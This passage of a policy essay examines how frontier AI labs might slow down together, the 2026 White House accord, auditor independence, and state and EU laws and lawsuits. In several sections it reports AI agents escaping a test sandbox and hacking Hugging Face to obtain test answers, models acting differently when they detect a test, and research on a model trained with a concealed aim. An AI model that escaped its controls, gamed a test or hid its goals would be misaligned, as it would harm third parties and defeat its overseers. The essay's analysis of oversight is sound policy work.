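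Karnofsky strongly rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some labs close behind the leaders would see a pause by others as an opportunity. Suppose lab B ignores the risk of disaster. It then expects to make $10 billion whether both labs race or both hold back, so it would gain nothing from an agreement. It would make $16 billion by racing alone, so the penalty would now have to exceed $6 billion to change its choice, and B would have no reason to vote for that penalty.

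### The calls to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies and democratic governments to control the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China on safety. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

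In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) makes more detailed proposals but still opposes a general pause. He wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

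Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic will experiment with a two-week version of that wait on its own. This is less than a quarter of what Amodei would accept if every rival had to do the same, which is consistent with the idea that labs will give up more when their competitors do too. Anthropic also delayed a new model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, and may extend the delay in January. So a lab can hold back without a rule that requires it, at least for a few weeks and while it is campaigning for legislation.

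On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Labs would have to agree on a measure first, because without one they couldn't tell whether a rival was keeping to a limit.

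Anthropic planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Labs would gain less from signing together than clothing brands did from the Bangladesh Accord. They would have less fear of being undercut, but they do not need the joint threat to suppliers that the Accord gave brands, because each lab controls its own models. Labs would also give up more, because a slowdown would delay the product they compete to sell, while the brands could still compete on their clothes.

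An agreement between labs to slow down is legally risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. To win, the subscribers must show that the companies agreed to act together, because similar statements by their leaders are not enough.

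The subscribers' suspicion is understandable, because a slowdown could protect the leading labs from competitors, as a strict labour code can protect a market leader. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition, so campaigning for a compulsory slowdown is legally safer for the labs than agreeing among themselves to slow down.

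## Can auditors of AI labs avoid the failures of social auditing?

On 29 September 2026, eleven days after the subscribers sued, six companies signed a White House accord in which each agreed to put controls on its models and to have an outsider audit them. The accord did not commit them to slowing down. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. President Trump also signed it.

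The text takes up about a page, most of which appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company must have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
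2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The wording on computer systems follows disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The need for a strong internal team was also in the news. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day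 of accelerating ambition*. The accord tells companies to "empower" the internal team but does not say whether the team could overrule an executive.

As with early labour codes, the companies largely wrote the rules. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta circulated the draft after a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed, though both had accepted the White House commitments of 2023. All six signatories are American, so the accord does not cover Mistral or any Chinese lab.

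The accord sets no penalty and gives no company the right to inspect another or complain about it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump nevertheless called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake. The signatories agreed only to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, though they accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps" in law one day.

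Opinions differed on how much this was worth. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it in many ways a positive step that left questions open. Robin Jia, a computer scientist who spoke to Rugaber and colleagues, doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing.

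### The dates set in December

Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

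| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

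The last item is worded less firmly than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, in the White House statement, the companies "aim to" hold the board meeting by that date, whereas they "committed to" having the minimum standards.

Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for the controls the auditor will examine. It could write those standards knowing who will apply them, or agree the scope of the audit with a firm it has already chosen. The board committee can also meet in January without an auditor's report because, as Stan notes, there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

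Even so, the dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have missed a deadline, and nobody will have to interpret vague wording to tell. It would help if companies had to name the auditor, but the reported commitments require them to announce only the roadmap publicly.

### The accord beside a social audit

| | Typical social audit | White House accord | Still unknown |
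|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The buyer or the supplier | The audited company | Whether anyone can reject its choice |
| Who pays | The buyer or the supplier | Not stated, but probably the audited company | The fee, and how long the contract lasts |
| What standard applies | The buyer's code, or a certificate such as SA8000 | The company's own controls | How strict the January standards will be, and whether all six will match |
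| What access the auditor gets | A visit of a day or more, with records and interviews | Not stated | Whether it covers unreleased models, internal logs and private talks with staff |
| Who reads the report | The client | The board committee | Whether the government or the public will see any of it |
| What follows a bad report | A corrective plan, and occasionally lost orders | The company fixes the problem and the board committee checks | Whether a serious fault must delay a release |

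A social auditor usually deals with a supplier and a buyer, and the buyer has at least some reason to want the truth about the supplier. Under the accord, the audited company also appears to be the auditor's client. In the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, auditors recorded slightly fewer violations when the supplier paid. Even then, they had to consider how the buyer would react if it later discovered a fault. An AI lab's auditor may have no equivalent of the buyer to consider.

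The board committee is meant to fill that gap. Its members may well be stricter than the managers, particularly if they fear being blamed for a disaster, but they also have a duty to a company that makes money by releasing models. The Fair Labor Association had outsiders on its board and still sided with Russell Athletic until universities cancelled their contracts with the company.

Secrecy would also undermine Trump's idea that companies will police each other. If OpenAI's auditor finds a serious fault and only OpenAI's board reads about it, neither Google nor a customer can object.

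Avani Desai, who runs the AI assurance company Schellman, has also criticised the accord, though the company would gain from stricter requirements. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a lab's controls, agrees to a narrow audit scope, and then issues a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

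The factory record supports this diagnosis. Auditors at Rana Plaza reportedly praised a building whose structure they weren't competent to judge. The record gives less support to accreditation, which Desai suggests as one remedy and Schellman already has. Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms, but it doesn't change who pays the auditors. Ali Enterprises held a certificate under a standard that relied on accredited auditors, and an accredited firm missed the anti-union motive at Russell's factory in Honduras.

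Desai also points to a new product from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The product combines a conventional examination of a firm's controls with technical tests repeated every quarter, which would suit a technology that changes within months. Both organisations stand to benefit if companies buy it, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that it finds serious faults.

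### Three outside reviewers

Labs already let some outsiders examine their models. The best known of these do not charge the labs, which removes the most obvious cause of audit capture but not the only one.

METR, a Californian non-profit, relies mainly on donations. It does not accept payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted computing credits and free use of their models. It gets only the access each lab agrees to give. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it test the model before release and see its reasoning, and answered questions about how it had been trained. METR estimated that GPT-5 would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, escaping human control or sabotaging its developers.

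METR also disclosed that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published report, a condition it said did not apply to its other reports. Their review may not have changed anything, but a factory audit would not inspire much confidence if the factory's owner had to approve the auditor's report. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a better model, because METR read the private version and still publicly questioned one of the company's conclusions.

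The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the British government, which gave it an initial £100 million. It has more money and staff than most non-profits, and its budget does not depend on pleasing the labs. But it is not a regulator, and labs give it early access to their models voluntarily. It decides what to publish, withholds details that could help attackers, and does not certify any model as safe.

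In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. On hacking tasks that the British team rated at apprentice level, the model succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and the best earlier model in the comparison succeeded 29 per cent of the time. Anthropic could use the results before the launch, but customers could not see them until the two institutes published their findings about four weeks after it.

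Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It had raised about $7.5 million by then. Its donors include AIUC, which has a commercial interest in more auditing, and some current and former employees of AI labs. AVERI set out to develop standards for audits rather than conduct audits, so it has not had to negotiate the same access and publication rights as METR. It publishes its own research.

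AVERI's first major work was a review of auditing practice rather than an audit of a lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors test particular systems for a limited time with limited access. At the highest, they verify a lab's conduct continuously and could detect even a determined attempt to deceive them. AVERI recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second, which requires more non-public information, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A signatory to the White House accord could choose any of the four levels, or something weaker.

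METR and the British institute do not need a lab's money, but they do need its permission to test its models. After a harsh report, the lab can invite a different reviewer to test its next model, or grant a week of testing instead of a month, without giving a reason. Reviewers who fear losing access could soften their reports, just as auditors who fear losing a fee do. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, but it does not always prevent criticism, since METR was willing to question Anthropic's conclusion. The multi-year access that Nguyen and colleagues propose would remove much of the pressure.

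### What the Gujarat remedies would need

In Gujarat, researchers got pollution auditors to report far more honestly by assigning them at random, paying them from a central pool, having others repeat some of their readings, and later linking their pay to accuracy. Audits of AI labs could adopt each of these changes, though some would be harder to arrange.

**Random assignment** needs a pool of qualified auditors. Suppose five groups are qualified to test for biological risk, but one helped design a lab's filters and another has just hired two of the lab's engineers. That leaves three without a conflict of interest. The lab may be able to guess which will come, and all three can expect to return. Random assignment would therefore make less difference here than in Gujarat, where researchers randomly assigned auditors to hundreds of plants. Its main benefit would be to stop labs from dropping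 auditors for being strict.

Someone other than the labs would have to run the draw. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the task force will communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum. If that industry body also assigned the auditors, the labs would still be choosing them collectively. The task force or a standards body with an independent majority on its board could run the draw instead.

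**Central payment** is the easiest of the four to afford. Suppose each audit takes ten specialists three months, each specialist costs a million dollars a year, and all six signatories have two audits a year:

12 audits × 10 specialists × ¼ year × $1 million = $30 million

Anthropic alone took in that much about every eight hours in the first half of 2026. The companies could split the bill by revenue, as brands split the cost of the Bangladesh Accord by production. Recruiting the auditors would be harder than raising the money. The same sum implies only 30 full-time specialists, but most people with the right skills work for the labs or hope to. A flat fee would have to be high enough to attract them. A rule against joining an audited lab for a year or two afterwards would reduce one conflict of interest but make recruitment harder.

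**Back-checks** require the second team to test the same thing as the first. A lab would have to preserve the exact version of the model, along with its filters and settings, because it might change them within a week. It would not have to hand over the secret weights, since both teams could run their tests on the lab's computers. To check that the weights were the same, the teams could compare a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them.

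Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the back-checkers would have to allow for chance. If the auditor reports that a filter fails on 3 per cent of dangerous requests, a second team that tries 200 requests of the same kind should expect about six failures, and between one and 11 would be unremarkable. If it found 20, the first auditor would have to explain the difference.

Repeating a test would reveal a careless or dishonest auditor, but not a mistake that both teams share. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, a problem that did not arise when sampling chimney smoke in Gujarat. The second team should therefore repeat some of the original tests and write others of its own. It should also check a random sample of the lab's ordinary records of how the model behaves outside tests, such as alarms from internal monitoring.

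**Paying auditors for accuracy** requires a correct answer to check their findings against, and for many AI risks nobody has one. A third party could create some by planting a known fault in a practice model and paying auditors more if they find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports a trial of the first step, planting a fault. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the aim. Three teams found it. The fourth could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

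One team's failure cannot prove that access made the difference, but it should worry anyone who plans to audit a frontier model through the same interface as its customers. The exercise also suggests an inexpensive entrance test. Before joining the pool, a group could examine several practice models, some with faults and some without, so that it could not pass by reporting a fault in every model.

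Labs can fairly object that deeper access risks leaks. An auditor who visits six competing labs could carry secrets from one to another, and anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole model. Auditors can work on the lab's premises, on machines that they cannot copy from, while the lab records what they open. This would protect the weights well enough in most cases. The risk of leaks would not justify hiding findings, since publishing a finding such as "the monitoring team reviewed only half of its alarms" would not reveal any weights.

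In Gujarat, more honest audits changed behaviour mainly at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was likely to punish. The accord has no equivalent threat of punishment. A simple substitute would oblige the auditor to send serious findings to the task force and the board at the same time, and to publish its own summary within a fixed period. The lab could ask for dangerous details to be removed but could not veto the conclusion. If it released a model with an unresolved serious fault, it would have to say so. Some statutes now require audits, but the companies could agree to all of this without waiting for a law.

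### Does it help to audit a lab against its own rules?

Under the accord, auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Critics of this kind of audit argue that it proves little, because a weak control can work as designed.

A lab's standard might require staff to review every alarm about its AI agents within 30 days. If an auditor samples 100 alarms and finds that staff reviewed all of them by day 29, it can accurately report that the lab met the standard. But an agent that broke into another company's computers could have finished within an hour, so a customer who saw only the words "independently audited" would feel safer for no good reason.

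The closest real example is Responsible Care, in which outsiders certified chemical companies' procedures without any detectable effect on emissions or accidents. Financial auditors avoid part of this problem because they check a company's accounts against rules the company did not write.

The critics are right that such an audit reveals little about whether a model is safe. But it can reveal a good deal about whether a lab is honest, and most disputes over AI promises so far have been about honesty. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to OpenAI's tests could have examined whether the model had long-range autonomy. In the dispute over Deep Think, an auditor could have asked Google when it ran its evaluations. In both cases the lab's own standard would have been enough, provided that someone outside the lab had a right to the answer.

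Audits could make the standards worse. A lab that knows an auditor is coming has a reason to replace "within 24 hours" with the vaguer "promptly", much as the Wal-Mart ruling favoured a buyer that had reserved a right to inspect instead of promising to inspect. Auditors could discourage this by giving two opinions, one on whether the lab followed its rule and another on whether the rule was good enough. METR did roughly this when it checked Anthropic's reasoning about the risk from its models and also gave its own view of that risk. The second opinion takes more judgement, and a lab will dispute it more often, so it needs an auditor who doesn't depend on the lab's goodwill.

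The minimum standards due on 31 January will be the first test of how seriously the signatories take their commitments. If all six publish them, anyone can compare them and see which company promised least, and the companies could use their regular meetings to adopt the strictest as a common rule. But the White House describes the standards only as "internal", and the reported commitments do not require publication. If the standards stay private, outsiders will be unable to tell whether a lab that failed its audit had stricter standards than one that passed.

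## Which AI commitments can now be enforced?

Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House accord came with no means of enforcement. Other promises have gained some legal force. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require labs to do part of what they once did voluntarily, and people who think a lab has misled or harmed them have sued under much older laws.

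### Four laws on frontier models

| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Report critical incidents; have an independent outsider audit safety practices every year | State attorney general | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
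| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act puts its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must explain how they manage risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage, but the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for doing so, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Another duty, quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, is to send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models the lab uses internally, so a lab that makes no assessment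 has nothing to summarise. The law also protects whistleblowers.

The Illinois House passed SB 315, an AI regulation bill, by 110 votes to none, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law requires a yearly audit (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). California's SB 53 does not, although an earlier draft included one starting in 2030. Tech Jacks Solutions' *The Compliance Moat*, written before the signing, reports that the Illinois bill left the audit method and the meaning of "independent" to later regulations. Those regulations will determine whether a lab can pick a lenient auditor.

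The EU has gone furthest in specifying what a lab must do. Its AI Act sets general duties for the most capable models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the act, while companies that refuse must show this another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must cover four named dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and must normally bring in independent evaluators.

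No regulator appears to have announced a fine under any of the four laws by early December 2026. California had an early chance to enforce its law in February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. If the state investigated, it has not published a result.

### The break-in that California did not have to hear about

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests and confined the models to a computing environment without internet access. Agents running on the models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and Hugging Face said they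 accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if all of the following are true:

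- the model used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- it did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour;
- the incident shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

Arnold and Llerena think the first two conditions were arguably met and the third probably was not. They object that nobody can judge such questions without the facts a report is supposed to supply. Even a compulsory report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so they have the same gap.

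European law may have done better. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report this incident under the AI Act, but that future ones may not be covered. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law had been in force for seven months, but legislators had no way to find out whether the labs were breaking it.

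### Why labs write a second framework

SB 53 requires a lab to follow the framework it publishes, so breaking any specific promise in the framework can be a violation. A lab could promise not to release a model until outside testers have failed to find a jailbreak that works on every dangerous request, or it could promise only to "take testers' findings into account". Both promises satisfy the law, but the lab could be fined only for breaking the first.

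Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and, shortly before SB 53 took effect, issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal requirement. Gallagher considers the framework much thinner than the policy because it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, but would learn little from checking.

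When Anthropic released its compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements. The scaling policy would continue to describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. This separation is reasonable up to a point. If Anthropic could be fined for missing any of its ambitions, lawyers would remove the ambitious parts, and the company would have nowhere to try out a safeguard it wasn't sure it could deliver. But the separation also let Anthropic drop its general duty to pause in February 2026 without changing the document that the state could enforce. OpenAI now has a separate legal framework too.

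SB 53 also covers the voluntary document in part. It forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or how it manages them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state could therefore act if Anthropic claimed in its scaling policy to have a safeguard that did not exist, but probably not if Anthropic promised to add a safeguard and later publicly changed its mind.

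A legislature could remove much of labs' incentive to promise little by setting a minimum for what a framework must contain, as the EU's code begins to do.

### Sixteen minutes of revenue

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to Herrera and Kahn's account of its share prospectus, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Over 181 days, that comes to

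$16.28 billion × 7 ÷ 181 ≈ $630 million a week

The largest fine for one violation is therefore about 0.16 per cent of a week's revenue. The table compares it with the highest penalties in New York and the EU.

| Law | Highest penalty | Time Anthropic needed to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 16 minutes |
| New York | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 16 or 48 minutes |
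| EU | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |

By Becker's reasoning, fines as small as California's will rarely deter a lab. Suppose proper testing would delay a model by a week and cost the lab 5 per cent of that week's revenue, or about $31 million. Even if the state were certain to catch a lab that skipped the tests, it would have to prove 32 separate violations, each fined at the maximum, before the fines exceeded that cost. Under the EU's rules, a single fine could approach a billion dollars.

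The comparison leaves out some consequences. An official finding that a lab broke its own safety framework could frighten business customers and help other plaintiffs, and staff would have to spend months producing documents. These may well matter more to a lab than the fine. SB 53 is also stricter than California's 2010 law on slavery in supply chains, which has no fine for failing to publish.

### California's case against OpenAI

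On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two old, general laws, not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, under which Marc Kasky sued Nike. The other forbids public nuisances, meaning conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares.

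Under the first law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. He claims that the company in fact spent weeks missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court agrees, the company's failure to follow a voluntary policy will have helped establish a breach of the law, even though no statute required it to adopt that policy.

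Xinhua reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27 cases. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the judge counted each loss of control as one violation, the total would be about $400,000. But judges can count misleading statements instead, and there may be far more of those. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for how it marketed pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations.

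Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a court order requiring it to change its practices. The order could matter most, because a judge could specify safeguards and punish OpenAI for contempt if it ignored them. The nuisance claim would support such an order without proof that OpenAI misled anyone. California's courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims before, including against companies that promoted lead paint, but nobody knows whether they will treat risky software testing the same way.

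OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major lab had identified. He also described what OpenAI has done since, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He has a point about other labs, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, but that would not make OpenAI's statements about its own testing any more accurate.

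The case is at an early stage, but it could be useful even if OpenAI wins, because a court can order the company to hand over documents on matters that outside investigators did not examine. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his earlier subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

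Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a separate class action in September in the San Francisco Superior Court under California's computer fraud act. The act lets owners of computers or data sue over unauthorised access if they have suffered damage or loss, a requirement that may exclude most Hugging Face users. The defendant must also generally have acted knowingly, and OpenAI will presumably argue that it never intended its agents to leave the sandbox. The plaintiffs reply that the agents' autonomy is no defence. A California law in force since January 2026 partly supports them, because it bars developers from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own, but they may still have to show what OpenAI itself knew. This case is also far from a judgment.

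### Can a safety promise mislead customers or investors?

Since the Nike ruling, companies can be sued under California's consumer law over factual claims about their own operations. A lab that says it monitors every test is making such a claim, although it might argue that it was addressing a public debate about AI and not its customers. An attorney general could sue more easily than a private plaintiff, who since 2004 has had to show a loss of money or property.

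Florida is making a similar argument about a different danger. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and Sam Altman, contrasts the company's public assurances about safety with the harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to users, as PPC Land explains. Other states have sued over similar harms. These cases concern what a chatbot tells children and vulnerable adults, so they do not test any frontier commitment. However, if a court rules that general assurances of safety can deceive consumers, other plaintiffs could easily cite that ruling.

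At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It has already done so over privacy policies, which are also voluntary promises. In 2012 Facebook accepted a binding order to settle charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports in autumn 2026 suggested that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and other developers. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI after the accord was signed, he did not mention the FTC.

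Investors who buy shares in a public offering can also sue the company over important false statements in its prospectus, and they don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic has therefore taken on a new legal risk by filing a prospectus, and has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Two cases suggest that courts would treat a company's aspirations differently from its factual claims. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders that the company had misled them by promoting its code of conduct while its chief executive was breaking it. The judges considered such a code aspirational, so it could not be false. Vale, a Brazilian mining company, had told investors that auditors had certified its dams as stable before one collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. American regulators accused Vale of obtaining certificates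 it knew to be unreliable, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $55.9 million.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" is almost impossible to prove false, while a claim that it ran a particular test before a release is easy to check. Securities law therefore protects investors mainly against lies about what a lab has already done. It also compensates them for losses on their shares, which have little to do with the harm to anyone a model injures.

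### Export controls without a published rule

The toughest action against any lab in 2026 relied on export controls, not on a safety promise. On 12 June the Commerce Department used these controls, which let it restrict technology transfers to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. If those models had brought in only a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, 19 days without them would have cost it about $170 million, far more than any single fine in California.

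An executive order that month had set up a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

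These events show that a government can stop a frontier model within days, which no social auditor could do to a factory. But this power is a flawed way to enforce commitments, because a lab that wants to avoid another withdrawal has no published standard to meet, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are acting on a real danger or a political quarrel. Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon makes a political motive hard to rule out in its case.

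### Have the 2026 incidents worked like factory disasters?

More than 40 brands signed a binding contract within a month of the Rana Plaza collapse. More than four months after the Hugging Face attack, the labs had signed only the voluntary White House accord. Illinois had passed its audit law before the attack became public. In late September, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked.

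The attack did change some positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required yearly audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. The request may be sincere, but a large company can also absorb compliance costs that would burden a smaller rival, as some market leaders found with labour codes.

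The attack on Hugging Face is more like the Tazreen fire of 2012 than Rana Plaza. After the fire, retailers proposed a scheme of their own, but no binding contract followed. The attack did limited damage and killed nobody, so campaigners had no bereaved families to support. Its victims also had no equivalent of the shop workers' union that could put pressure on H&M from inside.

Campaigners had a text ready. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. But a new AI law needs approval from a legislature and a governor, whereas in Bangladesh the companies could sign the unions' text themselves. The White House is also trying to override existing state AI laws. According to Gallagher, its March 2026 recommendations would do this without requiring labs to have safety frameworks or outside checks. Congress has not agreed so far.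 If it did, American labs would lose most of the binding duties described here, much as European companies escaped parts of the due diligence directive before it applied to them.

### The case against early rules

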